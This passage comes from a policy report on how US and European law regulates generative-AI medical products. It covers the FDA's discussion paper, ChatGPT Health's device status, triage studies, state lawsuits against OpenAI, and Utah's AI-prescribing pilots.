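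Such plans suit changes that a company can anticipate, but a device maker can't know what its model provider will release months later. It can specify the tests but not the change itself, and the FDA would have to decide whether that is enough. A new version might pass every test and still behave worse in some way that the tests don't cover. If the new model fails, the device maker must stay on the old version, find another supplier or withdraw the product. The plan binds only the device maker, so the provider has no duty under it to keep the old version available.

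Lenz identifies another gap in the FDA's quality-system rule. Under the rule, a design change to a product already on sale triggers a new round of verification. A generative device's performance may drift without an identifiable change, and she thinks the rule itself may need updating.

A master file might help with both notice and detection, since the FDA's list includes update commitments and audit logs. It is less clear what would happen if a provider broke its commitment. The FDA could stop relying on the file, but this would mainly hurt the device makers whose applications refer to it. The same commitment in a device maker's own contract with the provider would protect it better, because it could claim damages for a breach.

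### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) connects this to the difficulty of evaluating such devices in advance. The monitoring could consist of repeated benchmarks, independent clinicians' reviews of a sample of real conversations, and checks for gradual decline in the device's performance. The agency asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

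Innolitics has argued for this trade since 2024. A study before sale covers one version of the model and one group of patients, often months before launch, and a small company has to pay for it before it has any revenue. Monitoring covers the version that patients are using and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is paid to help companies through FDA review, so it has an interest in a cheaper route to market, but its point about versions is good, because a trial of a model that the provider replaces six months later provides little evidence about the replacement.

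Monitoring finds errors only after patients have been exposed to them. That may be tolerable for advice about poison ivy, where a wrong answer means a longer rash, but it would be much harder to defend for a stroke treatment, however good the monitoring is. Relying on monitoring also requires information that the device maker may not have. Without logs or notice of model updates, a company could see its device's error rate rise and be unable to find out why.

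The FDA has made a similar offer before. Its guidance on weighing the benefits and risks of new devices already lets companies use data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. It now faces pressure to be more willing, as it presented the discussion paper as part of the Trump administration's effort to bring AI medical products to market faster.

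### The comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they conflict on how the agency should regulate. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and device companies all commented.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) draws on the views of its members, which include device makers, health systems and model providers. The Chamber supports the two axes but wants the FDA to use them only for managing risk and deciding what evidence is needed. It argues that a high position on the grid should not automatically put a device in a higher class or on a slower route to market, because the law already has tests for those decisions. The FDA has not proposed such a link, but it also hasn't explained how the grid relates to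 the existing classes, so the Chamber has reason to raise the issue.

The Chamber's next two requests are hard to satisfy together. It wants objective criteria and worked examples, so that companies with similar products don't rank them differently. It also wants to avoid sharp cutoffs, where a small difference in wording brings a much larger burden, because companies would then design around the cutoff instead of the risk. The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum, which partly meets the second request but leaves more to each reviewer's judgment. Detailed examples at many points on the grid would probably help more than a formula.

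The Chamber objects to any presumption that products for patients are riskier. It contrasts a tool that gives a patient information to discuss at a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The FDA is cautious because patients usually can't check what they read, which is true with both tools, but the first leaves time for a doctor to correct a mistake. The Chamber is therefore right that how a tool's output leads to treatment matters, though the grid could account for this and keep the FDA's concern about patients.

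The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which might suggest that a device has general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising when to escalate. The Chamber and the FDA disagree less than the dispute over the word suggests. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency as saying it takes only high-level inspiration from how clinicians earn their credentials, and the proposed benchmarks would depend on each device's intended use. Still, the Chamber's objection has some merit, because a hospital buyer could misread a "competency" score as something like a medical licence.

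Device makers had opposed heavier monitoring before the discussion paper appeared. AdvaMed, their trade association, told the FDA in an earlier consultation that existing quality-system rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for checking devices after sale, as MedTech Dive reported. It warned that duplicate or prescriptive requirements could harm safety and innovation. AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, but in January 2025 the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market for generative AI, according to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025). Question 24 gives the radiologists some support, because quality-system rules that begin with a manufacturer's design change fit poorly when another company makes the change.

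Hospitals would have to provide much of the data for any monitoring, and many have little capacity to do it. The American Hospital Association wrote to the FDA in December 2025 on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations (*AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). According to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*, the association wanted the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices after deployment and to address shortages of infrastructure and resources. A small hospital may have nobody who can review a sample of a device's conversations each week. But some monitoring has to happen on the ward, because the device maker cannot tell from a distance that nurses have stopped checking the doses.

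In the 2026 consultation, groups representing healthcare providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), they argued that the tools' makers are best placed to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive for faults in the software, which doctors have no means of testing, but less persuasive when a hospital uses a device intended for adults on children.

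How much the groups are demanding also depends on which company counts as the developer. If it is the device maker, they are asking for something close to current law, but if it is the model provider, they are asking for much more than the FDA has proposed. Under the proposal, a provider could choose whether to submit a master file and would not become the sponsor of any device either way.

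## A consumer chatbot that answers medical questions: ChatGPT Health

The language model in UpDoc reaches patients through a company that answers to the FDA, but ChatGPT Health has no such intermediary. OpenAI trains the model, builds the product and offers it directly to the public, while stating that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. If ChatGPT Health is a medical device, OpenAI is both the model provider and the device maker. If it isn't, there is no device maker, and because people use it at home, there is also no nurse or hospital to catch a mistake.

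### From a separate tab to every conversation

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate space inside ChatGPT where people could link their medical records and apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal, then ask about test results, diet or insurance. A small group from a waiting list got access first. People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were not eligible, and medical records could be linked only in the United States.

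OpenAI later ended the separation and let ChatGPT use the linked health data in any conversation, with the user's permission. It did so because early users had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the full American launch on 23 July. Someone planning dinner could now get suggestions that allow for an allergy in their records. By the launch, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January, though most of them had not linked any records.

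In November, Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reported the next expansion. As of early December the product, now called Health in ChatGPT, was still limited to the United States, on free and paid plans. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, it can compare a new lab result with earlier ones, summarise what has changed since the last appointment and explain a chart when the user taps it. It can also send unprompted updates, for instance when it detects a new trend in data from the user's watch. It cannot change a doctor's records.

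OpenAI has also changed some of the terms. In July it said it would not train its models on conversations that used linked health data, whatever setting the user had chosen. According to the help page, whether it trains on those conversations now depends on the user's setting, though the synced records themselves are still excluded. The July launch was for adults only, but the help page has instructions for parents to turn Health off on a teenager's linked account.

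Since January, OpenAI's disclaimer has been that Health is meant to support medical care, not replace it, and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

### How much the disclaimer counts

Under American law, the FDA can look beyond a company's disclaimer to its other claims, the product's design and how it is sold. Some of this evidence favours OpenAI, because many of the advertised uses, such as choosing a restaurant or preparing questions for a doctor, are not medical functions, and the company repeats the disclaimer prominently.

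Other evidence points towards a medical purpose. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data* reports that the marketing in January showed users asking how to relieve symptoms. The product imports diagnoses, medications and lab results, which a general chatbot doesn't need. OpenAI also promotes its models as better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, a judgement nurses and doctors train to make when they triage patients.

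The FDA has overridden a wellness label before. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes fitness wearables, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP said the feature was for wellness, but the FDA answered that it was a device because blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing hypertension. The agency has since relaxed its policy on such wearables, but a wellness label still doesn't by itself keep a product from being a device.

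That reasoning is harder to apply to a chatbot, because WHOOP's feature always produced the same kind of number. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT why her ferritin, a measure of stored iron, has fallen. It might explain what ferritin is and list common reasons for a low result, as a health encyclopedia would. Or it might diagnose iron-deficiency anaemia and recommend a particular dose of iron. OpenAI can train the model to give the first kind of answer, but it can't guarantee that the model will do so in every conversation.

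If the FDA found a device function in Health, the rest of ChatGPT would not become a device. Under section 520(o)(2) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency regulates only the device functions of a product with several functions, although it may consider how the other functions affect the safety of the device functions. Separating the two is straightforward when the medical function has its own screen, but it became harder in July, when OpenAI made health data available in every conversation.

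### Why the decision-support exemption does not cover patients

In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition of a device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) sets four conditions, and the software has to meet all of them:

- It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample, or a pattern or signal from a signal-acquisition system.
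- It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, about a patient or in general.
- It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

ChatGPT Health easily meets the second condition. The first is doubtful, because the FDA has interpreted a "pattern" to include repeated measurements, such as those from a continuous glucose monitor, and a user's phone may hold months of these. The third condition rules it out because its recommendations go to patients, who are not health care professionals. It fails the fourth for the same reason.

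The restriction makes sense because the exemption relies on the reader to reject bad suggestions. A doctor can do that after seeing the guideline and lab values behind a suggestion, but most patients can't. OpenAI also offers ChatGPT for Clinicians, which could meet the third condition even if it ran on the same model. Meeting the fourth would depend on how well it showed doctors the basis for its answers.

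Failing the exemption doesn't make software a device. The software must still have a medical purpose, and other exemptions and policies may apply.

### The January 2026 guidance and the other exemptions

The FDA published new versions of two guidance documents on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI's announcement. The one on decision support mainly helps companies that sell to clinicians. The FDA previously expected exempt software to offer a doctor several options. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when the software gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The document did not extend the exemption to software for patients.

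The guidance on general wellness matters more for ChatGPT Health. It covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, either without mentioning disease or by referring to well-accepted links, such as the one between exercise and heart disease. The new version is more permissive toward wearables that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or glucose without piercing the skin. Makers may call these wellness products if they don't claim to diagnose or manage a disease. They may tell users that an unusual reading could be worth discussing with a doctor, but they may not name the disease it suggests.

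Section 520(o)(1)(D) exempts software that stores or displays lab results, unless the software is intended to interpret them. Under a separate policy on software functions and mobile apps, the FDA has chosen not to enforce device rules against some low-risk products, including those that use a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. Under this policy of enforcement discretion, the software may still be a device, and the FDA can later decide to enforce the rules.

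The table applies these rules to the functions that OpenAI describes.

| Function | Best argument for leaving it alone | How well the argument fits |
|---|---|---|
| Showing synced lab results | Exemption for storing and displaying data | Well |
| Suggesting a walk after a missed workout | General wellness | Well, if the advice doesn't concern a disease |
| Explaining what a lab result means for this user | It is education, not diagnosis | Depends on the answer, since the display exemption excludes interpretation |
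| Reporting a new trend in health data | General wellness | Well for sleep, poorly for a sign of disease |
| Advising whether a symptom needs urgent care | FDA policy on symptom checklists | Uncertain, because a chatbot does much more than run a checklist |

OpenAI therefore has a good argument for much of the product and a weak one for the answers that could do the most harm.

### What the FDA has said about general chatbots

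The FDA has not publicly classified ChatGPT Health or announced any action against it. Marty Makary, who headed the agency when it published the January guidance, gave the clearest statement of its attitude. He told Fox Business that the FDA would not try to police tools like ChatGPT or Google that simply provide information, and would not shut one down because of a single inaccurate result. He still wanted to guard against major safety problems.

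A statement in an interview is not a legal rule, and ChatGPT Health goes beyond "simply providing information". pharmaphorum's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health portal* described the disclaimer as unlikely to reassure many people, given the move towards lighter American regulation and documented cases of bad advice harming patients.

The FDA's August discussion paper ranks advice about chest pain as high-risk, which is harder to reconcile with a hands-off approach. But its risk grid applies only to products that are already devices, so a company with a cleared symptom checker could face demanding tests while a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users faces none.

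### The same product under European law

ChatGPT Health is not available in the European Union. OpenAI's announcement gives no reason. Device law may have contributed, as may the EU's strict rules on health data. Europeans can still ask ordinary ChatGPT about their symptoms and paste in a lab report.

The Medical Device Regulation probably excludes ordinary ChatGPT as general-purpose software. Its preamble also excludes software for lifestyle and well-being, which would cover the advice on sleep and exercise.

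ChatGPT Health would have a weaker case for avoiding device regulation in Europe. Under European guidance, software is a medical device if it does more than store, transmit or search data, does so for the benefit of individual patients, and is intended by its maker for a medical purpose. Explaining how one person's kidney results have changed over three years meets the first two conditions. Whether the product meets the third would depend on whether a regulator gave more weight to the disclaimer or to the promoted uses, several of which come close to monitoring a disease. If the product were a device, it would probably be in Class IIa or higher, and OpenAI would need a certificate from a notified body.

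In *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), Stephen Gilbert, who works on digital health regulation at Dresden University of Technology, and four co-authors argued that chatbots that help with patient care are medical devices under existing law, and that those available at the time could not gain approval. A device maker has to show that its product performs reliably, but a chatbot can invent facts, gives different answers to similar questions and accepts almost any input. They also thought that developers could build chatbots that would qualify for approval by restricting what the chatbots do and controlling their quality much more tightly.

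Products that give medical advice were already on the market without approval when Gilbert published *A future role for health applications of large language models depends on regulators enforcing safety standards* with Freyer, Wiest and Kather in 2024. The article warned that if regulators were too afraid of large technology companies to enforce the law, harm to the public would eventually force them to act, and the backlash could set back useful products as well.

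The opposing view is that ChatGPT is not a medical device. The law defines a device by what its maker intends it for, and a tool that also writes code and plans holidays has no medical purpose merely because people ask it medical questions. Nobody treats a search engine or a home medical encyclopedia as a device, though both lead people to diagnose themselves. Requiring approval for every chatbot that can discuss illness would force OpenAI either to put all of ChatGPT through device assessment or to make it refuse health questions. Refusing would take help away from users who have no doctor to ask.

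This is persuasive for ordinary ChatGPT but much less so for ChatGPT Health, which, unlike an encyclopedia, can import users' prescriptions and alert them to a change in their heart rate. OpenAI chose to build these functions, named the product after health and had physicians test it before release. The case made by Gilbert and his co-authors is stronger for a product like this than it was for the general chatbots of 2023. Their argument can't establish whether approval would make users safer, which depends on how good the advice is and what people would do without it.

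### How good the advice is

Weissman and colleagues induced GPT-4 and Llama 3 to give device-like output, which they judged using the FDA's decision-support conditions. In simulated emergencies, the models suggested some treatments that only trained clinicians should give. The study did not measure whether patients would be better or worse off.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested the January version of ChatGPT Health itself. Clinicians wrote 60 cases in 21 areas of medicine. The researchers ran each case under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care, which gave 960 answers. Each answer had to give one of four levels of urgency.

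ChatGPT Health did worst on the most and least urgent cases. It rated 52% of the true emergencies as less urgent than the doctors had. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, but told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation rose almost twelvefold when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. ChatGPT Health was also inconsistent in directing suicidal users to a crisis line, and did so less reliably when they had described a specific method.

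The 52% figure may reflect the test as much as the product. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (Fraile Navarro et al., 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2, on 17 scenarios. It compared an exam format like the first study's with messages written the way patients write. Overall accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher with the natural messages, and all five models recognised diabetic ketoacidosis every time in both formats. Some models advised emergency care in their own words but chose a lower level of care when they had to pick a letter. This study was smaller and did not test ChatGPT Health, so it can't show that the product is safe. Even so, the 52% should not be taken as the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses.

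Neither study involved real users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) was a randomised trial of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors and had to say what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

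| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Participants who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and were less likely to name a relevant condition. The models could give most of the right answers, but participants left out important symptoms, and when a chatbot mentioned several possible conditions they often settled on the wrong one. Two participants described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage and got opposite advice: one was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

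This is probably the most important of these results for a regulator, because it means a model's high score when tested alone does little to predict what happens to the people who use it. The models in the trial are now several generations old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. ChatGPT Health can also look up a medication the user forgets to mention, although a headache that began an hour ago won't be in the user's medical record.

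Most of the newer results come from OpenAI. The company reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which it gave to free users, became meaningfully better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. It also says that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test that OpenAI built with physicians' help and scores against their criteria. These results are good evidence that the models' answers have improved, but neither repeats the British trial. A regulator would want to see that trial run again with ChatGPT Health, current models and users' own records.

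### State law acts first

The first legal pressure has come from the states and from people who say ChatGPT harmed them. On 22 July 2026, the day before Health's American launch, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI over advice that he said had nearly killed him, as Notebookcheck reported. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that he also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. When he had a dizzy spell, the chatbot allegedly told him to take it easy and that he would recover with time.

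OpenAI responded by telling The New York Times that its terms of service rule out diagnosis and treatment and that newer models are better at recognising when a user needs professional care, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a second private suit, which alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. Both suits concern what the chatbot did in a conversation, which helps the plaintiffs because they don't have to show that ChatGPT is a device.

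The states have relied on consumer-protection law. Florida sued first, on 1 June, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits in their own state courts. California sued in November over deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

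The October complaints share long passages. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The complaints list medical advice alongside suicide, violence, delusions, children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa's petition adds that OpenAI failed to give proper warnings, and it cites parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son that the drug combination that later killed him was safe, according to Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Nebraska invokes its laws on consumer protection, deceptive trade practices and the design of online services for children.

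These laws apply directly to the model provider. A state has to show that OpenAI misled consumers or treated them unfairly, whatever the product's purpose. The disclaimer is evidence in device law that OpenAI did not intend a medical use, but a court hearing a deception case would read it alongside everything else the company told the public. The court might find that one sentence about diagnosis did not correct a general impression of safety. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), a private suit from July, similarly alleges that OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT-4o had safeguards to identify medical crises and encourage people to get help, and that those safeguards failed the user.

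OpenAI's two defences could also conflict. It can answer the states by pointing to its work with hundreds of physicians and its models' skill at spotting emergencies. The more it advertises that skill, the easier it is to argue that ChatGPT Health has a medical purpose.

Consumer-protection suits are a poor substitute for device regulation in other ways. They come after the harm, and the courts hearing them have no standard for how often a chatbot may miss an emergency. The suits also don't create a device maker's routine duties, such as reporting adverse events. But they can change products. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A similar settlement with OpenAI could require clearer warnings or independent tests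 of medical advice, but it would not bind other chatbot makers. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

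## AI prescribing under a state pilot in Utah

OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not for treatment, but two companies in Utah openly use AI to treat people. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions written by a clinician, and Nolla Health's writes new ones for acne. Under agreements with both companies, the state has waived some of its own rules.

### How Utah suspends its own rules

Every American state requires a licence to practise medicine, so a company whose software decides who may have a drug faces a legal obstacle at the state level, regardless of the FDA's position on the product. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements. Each agreement lets one named company test one AI product for up to 12 months without following particular state rules. The office may grant extensions, according to its *Frequently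 Asked Questions*. The agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

The office belongs to the state's Department of Commerce. Its director, Zach Boyd, told Fierce Healthcare (*Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*) that practitioners regard the boundaries between medical roles as "kind of sacred", but that redrawing such boundaries is the department's core expertise.

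### Doctronic's renewals

Doctronic and the state signed their agreement in October 2025, and the service launched in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the software to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug or change a dose. The original list of eligible medicines had about 190 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The agreement excludes controlled substances.

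A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the label and checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is still working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the renewal goes to a pharmacy; otherwise, the case goes to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

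In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI and the clinician agreed on the main diagnosis in 81% of cases and on the treatment plan in 99.2%. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, which tested the diagnosis of new complaints, not prescription renewals.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it was live, and asked for its immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board argued that every renewal needs a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That answered the board's concern for the moment,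 but later phases of the pilot are meant to run without anyone checking renewals first.

The state has since tightened the terms by removing two drugs, including the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, and changing the requirement for leaving the first phase. According to the office, the pilot could previously advance after 250 prescriptions in total, so the software could have begun renewing blood thinners on its own even if most of those prescriptions were for allergy pills. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions.

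Early results are encouraging. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the AI was generally too cautious. The law firm Hooper Lundy says that reported disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients.

Agreement between physicians and the AI is a limited measure, though. Reviewers are supposed to check how well the AI took the patient's history, but the pilot's terms don't require them to speak to the patient. If the patient never mentioned a symptom, the physician and the AI could make the same mistake. The sample is also small for detecting rare errors. If physicians checked 250 renewals and found no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as about 1 in 80.

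### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla's one-year pilot began on 5 October 2026. Adults in Utah can join for $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). They give basic health information and upload photographs of their face in different lighting, and the AI recommends a treatment. It can choose only from approved topical drugs, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

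Nolla's software has to do more than Doctronic's because no clinician has already made the diagnosis. But most mistakes with an acne cream do less harm than a mistake with a blood thinner. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Its medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

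Physicians check less as each pilot goes on. The press and the state describe Nolla's stages differently.

| | Doctronic | Nolla, in press reports | Nolla, in the state's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves first | 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | First 100 patients | Every prescription, by two physicians |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Daily, in a stage of about 500 patients | Weekly |
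| Long term | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample | At least 10% each month, and every reported adverse event |

The state's version is stricter at the start. Before Nolla can apply to leave the first stage, it also requires at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed exclusions "across hundreds of cases", which a stage of 100 patients would be unlikely to produce.

### A practitioner, a device or both

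The Division of Professional Licensing promises in the Doctronic agreement not to enforce the law on unlicensed practice when the AI authorises a renewal, and relaxes several telehealth rules. Federal law still applies, and Doctronic is responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal requirements. She asks whether Nolla's product is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot and, if so, got it, and whether federal law lets anyone but a human physician prescribe an acne drug. The "regulatory authorization" Nolla has announced came from Utah, which says its agreements are not an endorsement or approval of a product.

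Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is the practice of medicine and therefore for the states to regulate. Bressman (2026, *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*) thinks Doctronic's software meets the definition of a device under the FDA's guidance. When he wrote in April, the FDA had not commented on the pilot, and Doctronic said it had not been in contact with the agency. The state's office now says that its pilots don't interfere with the FDA's jurisdiction and that it coordinates with federal partners.

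Utah's argument shows that the state has a role, but not that the FDA has none. Adjusting a patient's insulin is also a doctor's work, and UpDoc still needed FDA clearance to do it. UpDoc follows a clinician's plan, whereas Doctronic's AI is meant to decide by itself whether treatment should continue. If acting like a practitioner exempted software from device law, the more independent product would get less federal review. The FDA doesn't seem to accept such an exemption, since its August discussion paper uses software that prescribes antibiotics as an example of a device function.

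As long as a physician approves every renewal, Doctronic could argue that its software falls under the exemption for decision support. That argument fails once renewals go straight to the pharmacy, so the product could become a medical device without any change to its code. Nolla's position is weaker from the start, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, and photographs used to diagnose acne probably count as medical images.

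Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told IT Brief UK that Doctronic's system could fall under state jurisdiction because it functions as a practitioner, though the FDA has said it can treat such AI as a device. He thought the agency might hold off, as it has with medical marijuana, which would leave the companies exposed if it changed its mind. The FDA has proposed testing devices that can perform a doctor's duties for clinical "competency." Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that the proposal has led other lawyers to doubt how far the agency's authority over such devices extends and to worry about confusion between regulators.

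### Who is liable

Under Utah's waiver, anyone harmed by a bad renewal can still sue Doctronic, and the company must also cover claims against the two state agencies. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk". Utah requires companies in the pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or to insure themselves, and bars them from broadly disclaiming liability in their terms of use.

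Every prescription is also issued under a human physician's licence. This gives the companies an answer to Gerke's question about who may prescribe, but in the later phases that physician may know nothing about the patient when the drug is dispensed. The state's office says that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement, in which the Division promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. A patient could still sue that physician for malpractice.

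Neither company has made clear whether its product runs on another company's general-purpose model. The Doctronic agreement describes a "multi-agent AI system", calls it generative AI and mentions a language model that reviews conversations, but it doesn't name a supplier. Nolla Health calls its technology proprietary, but it could still be built on another company's model.

If there is an outside model provider, it has no obligations to Utah under the Doctronic agreement. Doctronic alone has to monitor the system, send monthly reports and disclose any harm it learns of. The provider doesn't have to give notice of a model update or keep an old version running. The agreement also doesn't require the software to return to full physician review when the model changes, so the 250 checked prescriptions could have come from a model that Doctronic no longer uses. The state can end the agreement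 at any time for any reason, which would stop the renewals but wouldn't show what had changed in the model.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

Some researchers would replace arrangements like Utah's with a licence for the AI itself. Bressman, Shachar and Stern proposed this in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025) because the FDA's approach suits narrow tools better than models with many clinical skills. In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a version of this licence in JAMA for AI that acts without a clinician reviewing each case.

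Under the licensing scheme Bergman described to Penn LDI, an AI would first take all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialty exams, and would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate. It would then work under supervision in a clinic, much as a newly qualified doctor does in residency. If it did well, it would get a licence for particular tasks in that setting, to be renewed every year or two. For example, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe without a clinician.

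A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would certify these systems, and its decisions would bind the states. The states would still decide what a licensed AI may do and how closely someone must supervise it. Federal certification would prevent companies from seeking certification in the most lenient state, and would set a national standard in place of benchmarks negotiated one company at a time, as in Utah.

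Bergman's main reason is the shortage of doctors. The number of doctors limits how much care AI can add by helping them work faster, but AI that handles routine cases alone could provide care in places that have lost most of their physicians.

The American Medical Association rejects the idea of AI prescribing without a physician. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). The association represents people whose work AI might replace, but it could still be right about safety. An opinion piece in JAMA the same week argued that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes.

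Bressman supports licensing but thinks passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful test, because a model can excel at exam questions and still invent facts or agree too readily with a patient. In the British trial of chatbots, the models did well alone but the people using them did not, which supports his view. The supervised period in Bergman's plan would catch some of these failures, which makes it more valuable than the exams.

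Licensing also depends on whoever passed the test being the one who treats patients. That holds for doctors, but a provider can replace a model overnight, and an annual renewal would be far too slow to catch the change. The plan would need a rule that a significant model update suspends the licence until someone has retested the system. It would also need to say which company is responsible for a failure. Under the 2025 proposal, developers take on liability as the AI becomes more independent, according to Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner*. But as Penn LDI points out, one company may build the foundation model and another fine-tune it, and either could be called the developer.

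States might act before a federal office is set up. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, asserts state sovereignty over the practice of medicine and bars regulators from protecting the economic interests of human practitioners. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* is a similar model bill with an advisory board for autonomous practice. Utah has listed licensing among its long-term options. In its version, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training and the state would monitor a "digital residency".

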